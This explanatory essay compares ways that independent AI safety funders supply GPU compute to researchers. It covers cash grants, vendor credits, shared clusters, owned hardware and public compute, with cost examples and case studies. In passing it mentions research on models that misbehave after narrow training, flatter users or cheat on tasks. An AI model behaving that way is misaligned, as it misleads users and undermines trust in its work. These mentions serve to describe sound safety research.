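# How independent AI safety funders supply compute: cash, credits, shared clusters and owned hardware

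## What safety researchers need GPUs for and who can pay for them

AI safety research studies how AI systems come to behave in ways nobody intended, and how to detect and prevent this. Much of it is experimental. A researcher takes a trained language model, alters or questions it, and measures the result. These experiments run on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run most AI models. The leading AI companies have many GPUs, but academics, nonprofit labs and independent researchers mostly do not. A fairly small group of funders outside those companies has tried to fill the gap. Some give researchers money to rent GPUs. Others arrange credit with a provider, run a cluster for many groups to share, buy the hardware outright, or leave it to governments to supply compute.

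### Why buying a model's output is often not enough

A language model's weights, or parameters, are numbers that have to be held in GPU memory while the model runs. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes. The H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre GPU, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so larger models have to be split across several GPUs. Manufacturers build servers for this purpose, and one server, called a node, usually holds eight GPUs.

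A researcher can avoid all this by paying a company to run the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell access through a programming interface (API). The researcher sends text, and the company runs the model on its own machines, returns the output as text, and charges by the amount of text sent and returned.

A closed model is enough for some purposes. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) examined which kinds of scientific claim about language models a closed model can support. They consider it sufficient for showing that some model can do a task. They accept it "only in principle" for measuring how a model behaves, because the provider may change the model without changing its name. On one test of recognising prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and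 GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 releases, and neither GPT-3.5 release is still available to check. Providers also add hidden instructions and filters, so an outsider who sees a refusal cannot tell whether the model or a filter produced it. Michaelov and colleagues rule out closed models for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from the calculations inside it, because a closed model outputs only text.

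The alternative is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for download. The version stays fixed and researchers can inspect the internals, although Michaelov and colleagues add that some interpretability questions also require the training data or code. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists alignment and interpretability work among the research that an API alone cannot support. Almost no one outside industry can afford to train a comparable model from scratch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Downloading one costs almost nothing, but researchers still need GPUs to run it.

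### What the experiments consume

Compute is measured in GPU-hours, and one GPU-hour is one GPU available for one hour. Plenty of useful safety work needs very few. All the experiments in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) ran on a single 96-gigabyte GPU, and testing one model on one benchmark took less than one GPU-hour. The total compute budget for *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) was about 153 GPU-hours on eight A100s, an older Nvidia model. That is about 19 hours with all eight running.

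A language model picks its words partly at random, so one answer to one question is weak evidence, and repeating questions increases the compute a study needs. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models that had begun to misbehave more widely after narrow training in medicine, finance or sport. Each model answered 168 questions from outside those fields eight times. Researchers therefore had to generate and grade 4,032 answers to establish that the models misbehaved in 27% to 35% of cases. They have to repeat the test after every later change to the models.

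Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples to change how a model behaves, again multiplies the GPU time needed. Safety researchers use it to produce deliberately faulty models to study, such as ones that flatter the user or cheat on tasks. The outcome depends somewhat on chance, so careful researchers train the same model several times with different random seeds. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used five seeds for models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, but only one for the 70-billion-parameter models, "due to compute constraints". It therefore can't estimate how much chance affected the results for its largest models, arguably the ones readers would most like to know about. This is probably the most common effect of a GPU shortage on safety research: papers are still published, but with weaker evidence about the largest models.

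Compute needs vary most in interpretability research. Recording what happens inside a model during a few hundred prompts takes minutes or hours. At the other extreme, Anthropic researchers who had extracted millions of recognisable concepts from the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model guessed that finding all the model's concepts would take much more compute than training it had.

Published budgets are a poor guide to need because they show what researchers could afford and leave out experiments that nobody could pay for.

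### How rental works, with one calculation

Suppose a small team wants one eight-GPU node for two weeks. Eight GPUs times 24 hours times 14 days is 2,688 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour the bill is $5,376, and at $4 it is $10,752. (Both rates are round numbers for illustration.)

The team can rent GPUs on demand, with no commitment, and pay only for the hours it holds them. Idle hours count, so a node that someone forgets to switch off over a weekend costs as much as one running at full capacity. Alternatively, the team can sign a reserved contract for a fixed number of GPUs over months or years. The hourly rate is usually lower, but the team owes the money even when the machines are idle.

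Utilization is the share of available GPU-hours assigned to jobs. If the team's jobs fill half of the 2,688 hours, it has paid $5,376 for 1,344 useful hours, or $4 each instead of $2. A group that rented at $4 and used every hour would do just as well. Much of the debate over which form of supply is better depends on this calculation.

### The main independent funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest independent AI safety funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and as of September 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year. It also encourages the groups it funds to ask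 for larger compute budgets.

Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave about $10 million to AI safety in 2025. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates $20 million for 2026.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for wealthy donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its 2025 round came to $34.92 million, according to SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). Recommendations in the main 2026 round totalled $63.13 million.

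For years, individuals with small projects usually applied first to the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026 after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports that the successor fund started with about $1 million and expects most grants to be below $150,000. *Closing the LTFF* explains that the old fund's managers would oversee the distribution of up to three-quarters of its remaining money, mostly through a new joint funding round, Lightcone Commons.

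Manifund is a platform where anyone can post a proposal and donors or appointed "regrantors" can fund it within days. It moved about $5.9 million in 2025 and $7.05 million in the first ten months of 2026.

These sums cover salaries, offices and all other expenses, and the totals don't show how much went on GPUs. The sources also overlap. Moskovitz supplied $29.03 million of SFF's 2026 main round, nearly half, on top of the Coefficient money. A single lab also often draws on several funders. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the principal backers of one research nonprofit. A researcher outside such a lab who wants $10,000 for a node has far fewer funders to approach.

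### Five ways to supply compute

A cash grant is money that the recipient may spend on GPUs from any provider. A vendor credit is a balance that the recipient can spend with only one provider, usually at list price and before an expiry date. A shared cluster is a set of linked nodes that many research groups use under one operator. The operator may rent or own the machines, and the table covers the rented case. Owned hardware means GPUs that a funder, nonprofit or university buys outright, taking on the running costs and loss of value. Public compute is GPU time that a government supplies or pays for, usually on application.

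| Form of supply | Who holds the machines | Who bears the price risk | Who pays for idle time | Who decides which project runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash grant | A cloud company of the grantee's choosing | The grantee: a fixed sum buys fewer hours if prices rise | The grantee, for any hours held and not used | The funder chooses the grantee, who then chooses the experiments |
| Vendor credit | The vendor | The grantee, at the vendor's list price | The grantee, out of the balance; unspent credit lapses | The vendor or a partner funder approves the project |
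| Shared cluster on rented machines | A cloud company, under contract to the operator | The operator, at each renewal, or mid-contract if the market falls | The operator and its donors | The operator admits groups, and a queue orders their jobs |
| Owned hardware | The owner, on its own site or in a rented data centre | The owner, through what the machines are still worth | The owner | The owner |
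| Public compute | A public computing centre or a contractor | The government | The government | Officials or reviewers who judge applications |

Real offers often fit more than one row of the table. In its 2026 call for proposals, Schmidt Sciences let applicants ask for either money to buy compute or time on its own computing resources, and it also offered API credits. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* combined grants, desks and compute at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, and preferred people who would come in person.

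Vendors' offers vary widely in size. Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells the fine-tuning service Tinker, offered up to $50,000 in credits per project (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Two months later, Nvidia pledged computing time worth $50 million a year for five years to British academic labs that study the safety of AI agents, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). The labs will use the machines through Nvidia's UK cloud partners, Carrillo reported in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (2026). The $250 million total is a valuation, and the number of GPU-hours it represents depends on the hourly price that Nvidia and its partners assign.

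*Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?*, an early forum proposal for a compute provider independent of any university, promised to save researchers time on applying for compute and maintaining servers. It listed gatekeeping as the first potential problem. That worry was fair. By September 2025, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that runs a free shared cluster on rented machines, was taking new outside applicants only if they already held a Schmidt Sciences safety grant, according to its *Compute Cluster* page. Researchers who receive cash can choose their own experiments, but someone still has to approve the grant.

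### Where the advocates part

The clearest disagreement is about access during a shortage. Anyone with cash can rent a GPU when providers have spare ones. But when providers have none, or offer them only to customers who commit to hundreds of GPUs for several years, a $10,000 grant may buy no GPU time in the month it is needed. People who favour shared clusters or ownership want to secure machines before a shortage starts. Defenders of cash reply that shortages pass, and that holding machines in case of another one is expensive insurance.

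They also disagree about where rental prices are going. A reserved contract or a purchase fixes today's price, which saves money if rents rise and loses it if they fall. For some time it was safe to assume that rents would fall, because newer chips push down the rent on older ones. H100 rents fell until late 2025 and then rose through 2026, so each side can now cite recent prices as evidence.

Pooling can keep GPUs busy, because one group's jobs can run while another group writes up its results. But researchers tend to want GPUs before the same conference deadlines, so a cluster large enough for those weeks will have spare capacity in the others. Judging whether pooling is the better option requires measuring utilization and how long people wait in the queue.

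An owned GPU costs less per used hour than on-demand rental only if it is in use for more than a certain share of the time, called the break-even utilization. This threshold depends on the purchase price, electricity, staff, the number of years before the chip is obsolete, and rental prices. If rental prices double while the cost of owning stays the same, the break-even utilization halves, so a GPU that was not worth owning at 40% use may become worth it.

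## The case for cash grants

The main argument for cash grants is that they let researchers choose their own compute. A researcher planning an experiment usually has some idea whether it needs one old GPU for a month, eight new ones for a weekend, or only paid access to a closed model, while the funder mostly has to guess. Plans also change once the first results come in, and a grantee with cash can then buy something different, which a grant of 5,000 GPU-hours on one cluster doesn't allow.

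Four projects from 2023 show why cash grants matter. Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, was supervising these outside projects on aligning language models, and they had run short of compute. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of Manifund's regrantors, gave them $400,000 in two payments. According to Manifund's *4 different projects*, 11 full-time researchers led the work, three from universities and eight from MATS, a fellowship that trains new AI safety researchers. The nonprofit FAR.AI administered the money.

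These projects needed much besides GPU time. One tested whether debates written by GPT-4 could help Claude with tasks that Claude was worse at. Another tested language models for flattery and wanted to run more of its tests on GPT-4. Free access to a GPU cluster would not have helped either project much, because GPT-4 is a closed model.

Cash also makes it easy to leave a provider that turns out to be slow, expensive or full. *The serious people are in War Mode*, a fellow's account of the January to March 2026 MATS programme, advises newcomers to open accounts with half a dozen companies in the first week, put about $100 in each, and see which ones suit the project. Some of those companies rent out GPUs and others sell access to models.

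A grantee can sometimes move money between compute and living costs as well. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues list $80,000 to David Udell for a year's stipend and compute, and $13,000 to Simon Lermen for three months of both, in *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*. Unless the terms forbid it, a grantee who receives a single sum can work for longer by spending less on GPUs, which is a good reason not to waste GPU time. MATS fellows have less reason to save, because their compute budget is separate from their stipend. The fellow who wrote the 2026 account thought the team could have been a lot stricter about its spending, which is one person's impression but is consistent with that incentive.

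### How a compute budget is estimated, approved and topped up

It is hard for an applicant to know in advance how many runs a project will need and how many hours each will take, though the bill is easy to work out from those two numbers.

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) shows how inaccurate estimates of GPU-hours can be. Training with default settings took about six times as long as the researchers had calculated from the number of operations a model needs and the chip's advertised speed. By trying combinations of known efficiency methods, they then cut the training time by a factor of 4.3 on average. One model with a billion parameters took 41 days to train on four A100s with default settings and 18 days with the best ones. At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, the better settings reduce the cost from $7,872 to $3,456. An applicant who times a short trial run will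 estimate the hours much more accurately than one who works from the chip's specifications.

Applicants also tend to forget to count runs that go unpublished. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked first authors how many GPUs they had used and compared the answers with their papers. Of 140 papers that gave a figure, 65 understated the number of GPUs used and 21 overstated it. Some authors said they had used the extra GPUs for experiments they left out of the paper. The MATS fellow also underestimated what experiments would cost, assuming before the programme that an ordinary salary would cover them.

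Cash grants for compute vary widely in size. Zhang and colleagues list $1,500 for Joshua Clymer to rent A100s, $2,000 for Felix Binder, and $10,000 for a year of Scott Viteri's compute. Yuxiao Li received a $35,000 stipend plus $10,000 for compute. At $2 per GPU-hour, Clymer's grant would pay for 750 GPU-hours, or about four days on an eight-GPU node. That was enough for a published paper and benchmark, in which Clymer and co-authors found that models trained to judge answers to easy instructions did not reliably generalize to hard ones. ARM Fund's *Grants* lists a much larger grant of $200,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund to start up computing resources for David Krueger's research group at Cambridge.

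Approving a $1,500 grant is mainly a judgement about the person and the idea. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers liked Clymer's proposal partly because it was cheap. When they disagreed about an application, they voted, and they leaned towards funding it if one manager was very keen and the others were neutral. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) also invited small requests in its 2025 call for technical safety research, where it expected to spend about $40 million over five months on proposals of many sizes, from quick grants for API credits upwards.

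Larger programmes go through budgets line by line. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) received more than 800 applications to the first round of its Alignment Project, which pools money from governments, companies and philanthropists. Its staff worked with the 101 shortlisted applicants on their plans and budgets before expert reviewers saw the full proposals, and 60 received funding.

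Top-ups are usually informal. Aschenbrenner expected his first payment to last Perez's projects a couple of months, and meanwhile tried to get API credits from OpenAI. In October 2023 Perez reported that two of the projects had become conference submissions, that the remaining money would last about six weeks, and that the debate project was about to need more compute. Aschenbrenner then gave his remaining $200,000. Paying in stages let him see results before committing the rest. It also left a group of full-time researchers six weeks from running out of money, and dependent on a regrantor who had no budget left after the second payment.

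MATS instead has a standard allowance, which in early 2026 was $1,000 per fellow per week for compute, or $12,000 over the programme. Fellows could ask for more, and one fellow and a teammate requested another $3,000. A few fellows doing reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better attempts, spent more than $40,000 each in three months.

### Are researchers scarcer than compute?

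Some supporters of cash grants even argue that funders needn't set money aside for compute at all. They say good researchers are the scarce input, so a funder should pay for people and let them buy the GPU time they need. They usually cite *The Main Resource is the Human*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

The survey in *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) used a list of email addresses for 27,172 US-based authors from 20 leading AI journals and conferences and 3,894 people in AI jobs in industry. In the spring and summer of 2022 it received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, less than 2% of the list. Two-thirds of those who completed it worked in academia.

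Ninety percent of respondents said that specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, 52% said they would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth said they would first buy compute. Respondents had dropped projects for lack of data or people more often than for lack of compute, and 43% had never rejected a project because of compute.

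This is decent evidence about AI research as a whole in 2022, but much weaker evidence about safety research now. The survey ended four months before ChatGPT came out, it covered robotics and computer vision as well as language models, and Gelles and colleagues did not report safety researchers separately. Respondents had also adapted to the compute they could get. One said they deliberately chose projects that a lack of compute wouldn't delay, and 76% had revised a project at least sometimes because they had too little compute.

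The heaviest users of compute were also the most worried about it, and the academics among them were the most worried of all. An average over all AI researchers is therefore a poor guide to the needs of someone who fine-tunes 70-billion-parameter models. Gelles and colleagues warn that handing out compute broadly may mostly help people who already use a lot. That would be a problem for a general research policy, but a safety funder may not mind if those are the people whose experiments it wants to support.

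The respondents preferred cash to compute. When asked what the government could usefully provide, 325 chose grant funding and 268 chose compute. One wrote that it was better to give money and "let the users themselves determine what they need". Respondents could choose both options, though, and a grant can also pay for things other than compute, such as a student.

Later surveys measured access more directly. In April 2024 Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions, most of them PhD students. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Of the respondents, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, so a grant of a few thousand dollars would have given them one. Two-thirds rated their institution's cluster three out of five or lower, and some complained of waiting two or three days for GPUs, and longer before deadlines. Khandelwal and colleagues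 recruited through social media and academic chat groups, so people unhappy with their GPU access were probably more likely to answer. But the respondents' work was fairly close to safety research, since 57% used GPUs to analyse models and 70% to 80% used them for jobs such as fine-tuning and running models.

Publication records give more support to the view that compute is secondary. Hao and colleagues found that accepted papers on large general-purpose models used a median of four GPUs, and that GPU counts were only modestly correlated with citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) covers 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. Papers with more GPUs got somewhat more citations, but GPU resources explained little of the difference in citations between papers. Both studies rely on published papers, which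 leave out the experiments nobody could afford, and most of those papers don't report their GPUs.

*What AI practitioners told us about the real bottleneck in AI development* (Bhatia, 2026) reports a survey of 121 practitioners on what most holds back safety and alignment work. Human feedback came first at 30%, then evaluation at 24% and gaps in theory at 22%. Compute and other resources came to 15%. Bhatia's employer, Prolific, sells human feedback, so it has an interest in that ranking. The respondents also worked at leading AI companies, large corporations and startups, many of which have plenty of GPUs, so their answers are poor evidence of what limits an independent researcher with $10,000.

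Spending by training programmes is probably better evidence than survey answers. MATS describes AI safety as short of talent, yet its compute budgets have grown much faster than its stipends. The table counts the 12-week programme as three months.

| MATS cohort | Stipend per month | Compute per month | Compute per dollar of stipend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026, as first advertised | $5,000 | $4,000 | $0.80 |
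| Autumn 2026 | $5,000 | $8,000 | $1.60 |
| Winter 2027, technical tracks | $6,400 | up to $16,000 | up to $2.50 |

MATS first offered its summer fellows $12,000 of compute for the whole programme, though one fellow reports that this later rose to $2,000 a week. It then advertised $8,000 a month for the autumn, and set the winter ceiling at $16,000 a month for technical work and $8,000 for everything else. These are allowances, so actual spending may be lower, and MATS also pays for housing, meals, travel and staff. Still, although MATS exists to relieve a shortage of people, it has concluded that each technical fellow may need more money for compute than for a stipend.

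The claim that people are scarcer than compute was roughly right for AI research in general in 2022, but looks doubtful for experimental safety work in 2026. This does only limited harm to the case for cash, because researchers who are short of compute can buy it with cash. It does weaken the case against earmarking money for compute. Applicants who are used to having four GPUs plan experiments for four GPUs, and a separate compute line in the budget shows them that they can ask for more. Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to request larger compute budgets, which makes sense if they have been asking for too little.

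### What small buyers lose, and what funders can do about it

A single grantee renting a few GPUs pays the listed price. Khandelwal and colleagues put the cost of reserving an eight-A100 server from Amazon for five years at about $650,000, compared with less than $200,000 to buy one. Grantees can rent elsewhere, and few small projects last five years, but they have no bargaining power with any provider. This matters more for larger grants. A 30% discount would save $450 on Clymer's $1,500, which would hardly pay for the time spent negotiating. On the $40,000 that some MATS fellows spent, it would save $12,000.

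The obvious remedy is pooled purchasing, in which one organisation negotiates a rate for many grantees, who still choose what to run and when. MATS already does something close to this, since its compute team hands out access to many providers from a central budget. But providers give their best discounts to customers who commit to a quantity, so someone in the pool has to promise to buy, say, 500,000 GPU-hours and pay for them even if the grantees go elsewhere. A pool that commits to enough hours is in nearly the same position as the operator of a shared cluster on rented machines.

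Separate grantees also repeat each other's engineering. The MATS fellow had never used a GPU before the programme and went through several setups, believing each was efficient until a better one turned up. If a few hundred newcomers a year do the same, the waste is considerable. Some of that effort is training, though, and a shared cluster has its own software and queue to learn. A few of Gelles and colleagues' respondents wanted technical staff alongside any government compute for this reason. A funder could remove much of the duplication without buying any machines by paying an engineer to maintain common setup scripts and answer questions.

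At universities, overhead may take up part of a grant for compute. Overhead, also called indirect costs, is a percentage that universities add to a grant's direct costs to pay for buildings and administration. Under US federal rules, universities don't charge overhead on equipment. They normally do on cloud computing, which counts as a service, although some waive the charge. Suppose a university applies the same rules to a private grant of $100,000, with an overhead rate of 50%. If the grant is for cloud computing, about $66,700 pays for GPUs and $33,300 for overhead. If it is for a server, all $100,000 pays for the server. This gives the researcher a reason to buy hardware even when renting would suit the work better.

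Private funders can limit overhead by setting their own terms. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems, accepts compute as a project cost and caps overhead at 10%, according to its *Research Grants 2025*. If the university agrees to those terms, at least $90,000 of the $100,000 would reach the provider. A funder can also keep the compute money out of the university's accounts by providing compute directly. UK AISI offers recipients of Alignment Project grants, which ranged from £50,000 to £1 million in 2025, dedicated cloud computing as well as cash. Alternatively, a nonprofit such as FAR.AI can hold the money and pay the bills, as it did for Perez's projects.

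Applying for a cash grant takes time, and the application may fail. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, point out that no one reimburses the work that goes into failed proposals, and that this hurts researchers with heavy teaching loads and little administrative help the most. The US National Science Foundation's success rate for proposals fell from 26% to 19% in the 2025 financial year. Safety funders can be much quicker. *Find funding fast* describes some that take months to decide and others that confirm within days, and Aschenbrenner made his first grant within days of hearing from Perez. Researchers can get a quick decision more easily if a regrantor already knows their work.

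Rising prices are the hardest problem for a fixed grant. H100 rental prices rose through 2026, so a team that budgeted at the end of 2025 and rented the following autumn got fewer hours than it had planned. It then had to drop runs or ask for more money, which neither Manifund nor MATS had promised.

A top-up clause would turn that hope into a commitment. The funder would agree in advance to pay the difference, up to a limit, if the market rent for a named GPU rose above the budgeted rate. The payment should depend on the market rent rather than the grantee's own bill, so that the grantee still has a reason to economise. But a fund that holds back an extra 25% against every compute grant to cover these payments can make a fifth fewer of them.

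A top-up clause covers a higher price, but it doesn't help when providers have no compute to rent out. Money doesn't always buy more use of closed models either. Safety testers interviewed for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) often had to share one rate-limited API connection with other testers, and reached its cap before finishing a thorough evaluation.

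## The case for vendor credits

Credits can get researchers much more compute than a funder's cash would buy, because idle GPUs cost a cloud company very little to lend. The company has already paid for the GPUs and the data centre, so the main added cost is electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. If cooling and the rest of the server use as much again, an hour of use costs about 14 cents at an illustrative 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Amazon's list price for that hour was $6.88 in the October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). On those figures, Amazon could give away $100,000 in credits for about $2,000 of electricity. It might also gain some paying customers, since researchers who learn a vendor's tools on free credits often have grants to spend later.

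All this assumes that the vendor has idle machines. The Next Web reported in *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* (2026) that Google's own researchers were competing for the AI chips it designs, called tensor processing units (TPUs), because the company had promised so many to Anthropic and Meta. When customers will pay for every hour, the vendor loses a sale for each hour it gives away. Credits are therefore likely to be generous when GPUs are easy to rent anyway, and hard to get in a shortage.

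Credits reach safety researchers in three main ways. Some vendors run open programmes that any researcher can apply to. A funder or university can negotiate a block of credits and hand them out to its own people, as governments do within some public compute programmes. AI companies also give API credits, which cover use of their own models instead of GPU time.

Negotiated credits are probably the least developed of these in AI safety. In 2023 a single regrantor, Aschenbrenner, tried to get some from OpenAI for four projects. Universities negotiate credits more routinely. *Research of Impact*, the 2022-23 annual report of the University of Pittsburgh's Center for Research Computing, describes a scheme with Amazon that offered the university's researchers up to $5,000 each in credits, plus training and technical support. By the end of May 2023 the centre had approved 16 of 30 proposals, so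 the credits came to at most $80,000. A large safety funder could offer a vendor more than this scheme did, because it has already vetted its projects and its grantees will go on to spend millions on compute.

### Google's TPU Research Cloud

Google has been giving researchers free TPU time since 2017. *Introducing the TensorFlow Research Cloud* (Stone, 2017) announced a cluster of 1,000 TPUs for this purpose. The programme, now called the TPU Research Cloud (TRC), was open to people outside universities from the start. Each project got a limited amount of compute time, but researchers could apply repeatedly.

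An accepted applicant receives a temporary quota of TPUs in their own Google Cloud account. According to Google's *FAQ*, participants must give Google detailed feedback, follow its AI principles and share their results publicly, though a blog post or open-source code is enough. They pay for storage and for the ordinary servers that drive the TPUs, but Google says this cost is generally minimal. The quota doesn't work with Vertex, Google's managed machine-learning service.

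Google doesn't specify how long "temporary" is, but *tpu-trc-quickstart*, lijiajie-git's instructions for new participants, last checked in June 2026, gives the usual period as 30 days. Each quota is for a particular type of chip in a particular data-centre zone, and participants can't move it to another. Part of a quota may be "spot" capacity, which Google can take back at any time with about 30 seconds' warning. In lijiajie-git's experience, spot machines last a few hours on average, so anyone training a model on them has to save the model's state often.

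Even 30 days can be worth a lot. A v4-32 is a group of fourth-generation TPUs spread over four host machines. A v4-8 is a quarter of that size and costs about $13 an hour, according to *Appendix C. Using Google Cloud TPUs* in Manning's programming guide. At that rate, running a v4-32 for 30 days would cost about $37,000, nearly four times what the Long-Term Future Fund gave Scott Viteri for a year of compute.

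Some groups have kept their access for years. InstaDeep, a British AI company, joined in 2022 and made TRC its main research infrastructure, according to Google's *Researcher Spotlight*. That page is a collection of testimonials, so it leaves out anyone who gave up, but it does show what researchers do when compute isn't the limit. Ruiqi Zhong at Berkeley, for example, wanted to know whether larger language models are worse than smaller ones on particular questions. Two training runs of the same model could disagree on 8% of the answers, so Zhong's team trained each size of model from scratch ten times and fine-tuned each copy five times. This gave them 50 models per size, while many safety papers have one or a handful.

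The main drawback for the researcher is porting. Most safety researchers write code for Nvidia GPUs, usually in the PyTorch framework, and it often needs changes to run well on TPUs. If porting takes two weeks, it uses up almost half of a 30-day quota, or a sixth of a 12-week MATS fellowship. Researchers can avoid some of this waste by testing their code on Google Colab, a free browser-based service, before they accept the quota. Porting is also getting easier. By early November 2026, Google had open-sourced TorchTPU, which runs PyTorch natively on TPUs. Larger TPU groups are also vulnerable to host failures. A group of 64 recent chips is spread over 16 host machines, and by default one failed host stops the whole job.

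At least some interpretability researchers have found the work worthwhile. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) used TRC compute to study how a language model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. The researchers broke down the internal activity of Gemma 1 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters, into simpler features. Some features recognised which task the examples showed, and others carried it out. Disabling the features that recognised the task also disabled those that carried it out. Earlier work with the same method had used a model about one-thirtieth of the size. The project came out of MATS, which gives its fellows money for compute, so free TPUs can supplement a cash budget as well as replace one.

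### How EleutherAI used donated compute

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat server for volunteers who wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model. It is now a nonprofit with 15 full- and part-time staff, and part of its work is on safeguards for open-weight models. For most of its history, it has depended on compute that other organisations gave it.

Google was the first supplier. Connor Leahy, one of EleutherAI's founders, still had a large TRC quota from an earlier project, and the volunteers used it to train models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. The TPUs were plentiful but hard to use. In its account of that first year, EleutherAI (2021) complains at length about TensorFlow, the framework it had to use on TPUs at the time, and about an even more obscure library on top of it.

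In January 2021 CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, agreed to provide EleutherAI with the GPUs to train a model on the scale of GPT-3. Neither side paid the other. In return, EleutherAI promised to thank CoreWeave prominently, publish the model's weights, and work on a compressed version that would be cheaper to run. It had already planned to do the last two, so the terms were very favorable to it.

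A global chip shortage then left EleutherAI waiting for the new GPUs with its code ready to run. In the meantime, some of the volunteers went back to their spare TPUs, wrote new software in JAX, a framework that suited those chips better, and trained GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. CoreWeave's cluster was ready in the second half of 2021, and EleutherAI needed another two weeks to get it working properly. The model trained on it, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in February 2022, 13 months after the deal. It had 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, but for a time it was the largest open-source language model in the world.

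CoreWeave also benefited. It promoted the model to its cloud customers and offered it on GooseAI, a paid service it ran with a partner, at up to 70% less than OpenAI's prices.

Free GPUs didn't give the group's members an income, however. After the release, many of the leading members took jobs elsewhere and the group almost stopped working. EleutherAI found it very hard to keep unpaid members whose new skills were worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Stability AI, an image-generation company, helped revive the group later in 2022. It also provided the compute to train the models in *Pythia* (2023), a suite for studying how a model's behaviour develops during training. CoreWeave supplied some of the compute for evaluating the models.

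Data Center Dynamics' *Foundation and empire* calls all this a "patchwork" and adds SpellML, another small cloud company, to the list of suppliers. It attributes the move from Google to CoreWeave to funding running out. According to EleutherAI's own account, which is probably more reliable, the group still had spare TPUs months after the CoreWeave deal.

The arrangement has since produced work directly on safety. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between EleutherAI and UK AISI, removed text about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge. CoreWeave again donated GPUs, and the team also used Isambard, a British public supercomputer. Research like this is expensive because it involves training several models from scratch. Filtering the data alone took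 80 H100s about a day and a half, which would cost about $20,000 at Amazon's list price. EleutherAI's annual budget was under $3 million in early 2025, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025).

Donated compute let EleutherAI, a group with little money, train models that a typical safety grant wouldn't have paid for. In exchange, it had to accept whichever chips were on offer, rewrite its software to suit them, and wait for most of a year when they were late. Its volunteers had day jobs and could put up with that, but the wait would have been much more expensive for a lab that had to pay salaries.

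### What researchers could apply for in 2026

TRC may no longer be accepting new applicants. Google's application form, *Accelerate your research with the TPU Research Cloud*, has stopped accepting responses, and the programme's main page, *TPU Research Cloud*, no longer has its "Apply now" button. Google still invites people to sign up in the FAQ, so it isn't clear whether this is a pause, a closure or neglect.

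Google ran a separate award scheme for TPU research in 2026, with a deadline of June 30. *Unlock Funding and Compute for Your ML Research!*, a university lab's summary, lists a cash gift of $25,000 to $100,000 plus TPU time, cloud credits and help from Google's engineers. The cash can pay a student to do the work, which addresses the trouble EleutherAI had. But only university faculty and PhD students with a faculty supervisor could apply. The research themes included healthcare, climate and faster training but not AI safety, so applicants would have had to present an interpretability project as something else.

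Standard research credits from the large clouds are much smaller. Google offers faculty, PhD students and postdocs at the University of British Columbia up to $5,000, according to UBC ARC's *Google Cloud Platform*. Google lists eight-GPU H100 nodes at $11.06 per GPU-hour, so $5,000 would pay for one node for a little over two days. Manning warns that Google's free credits for new customers don't cover GPUs or TPUs.

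Two of the larger offers in 2026, the Tinker credits from Thinking Machines and Nvidia's pledge to British academic labs, came from companies that aren't traditional cloud providers. Researchers without a university post can't apply for most of these programmes, and they are also the least likely to have access to a university cluster.

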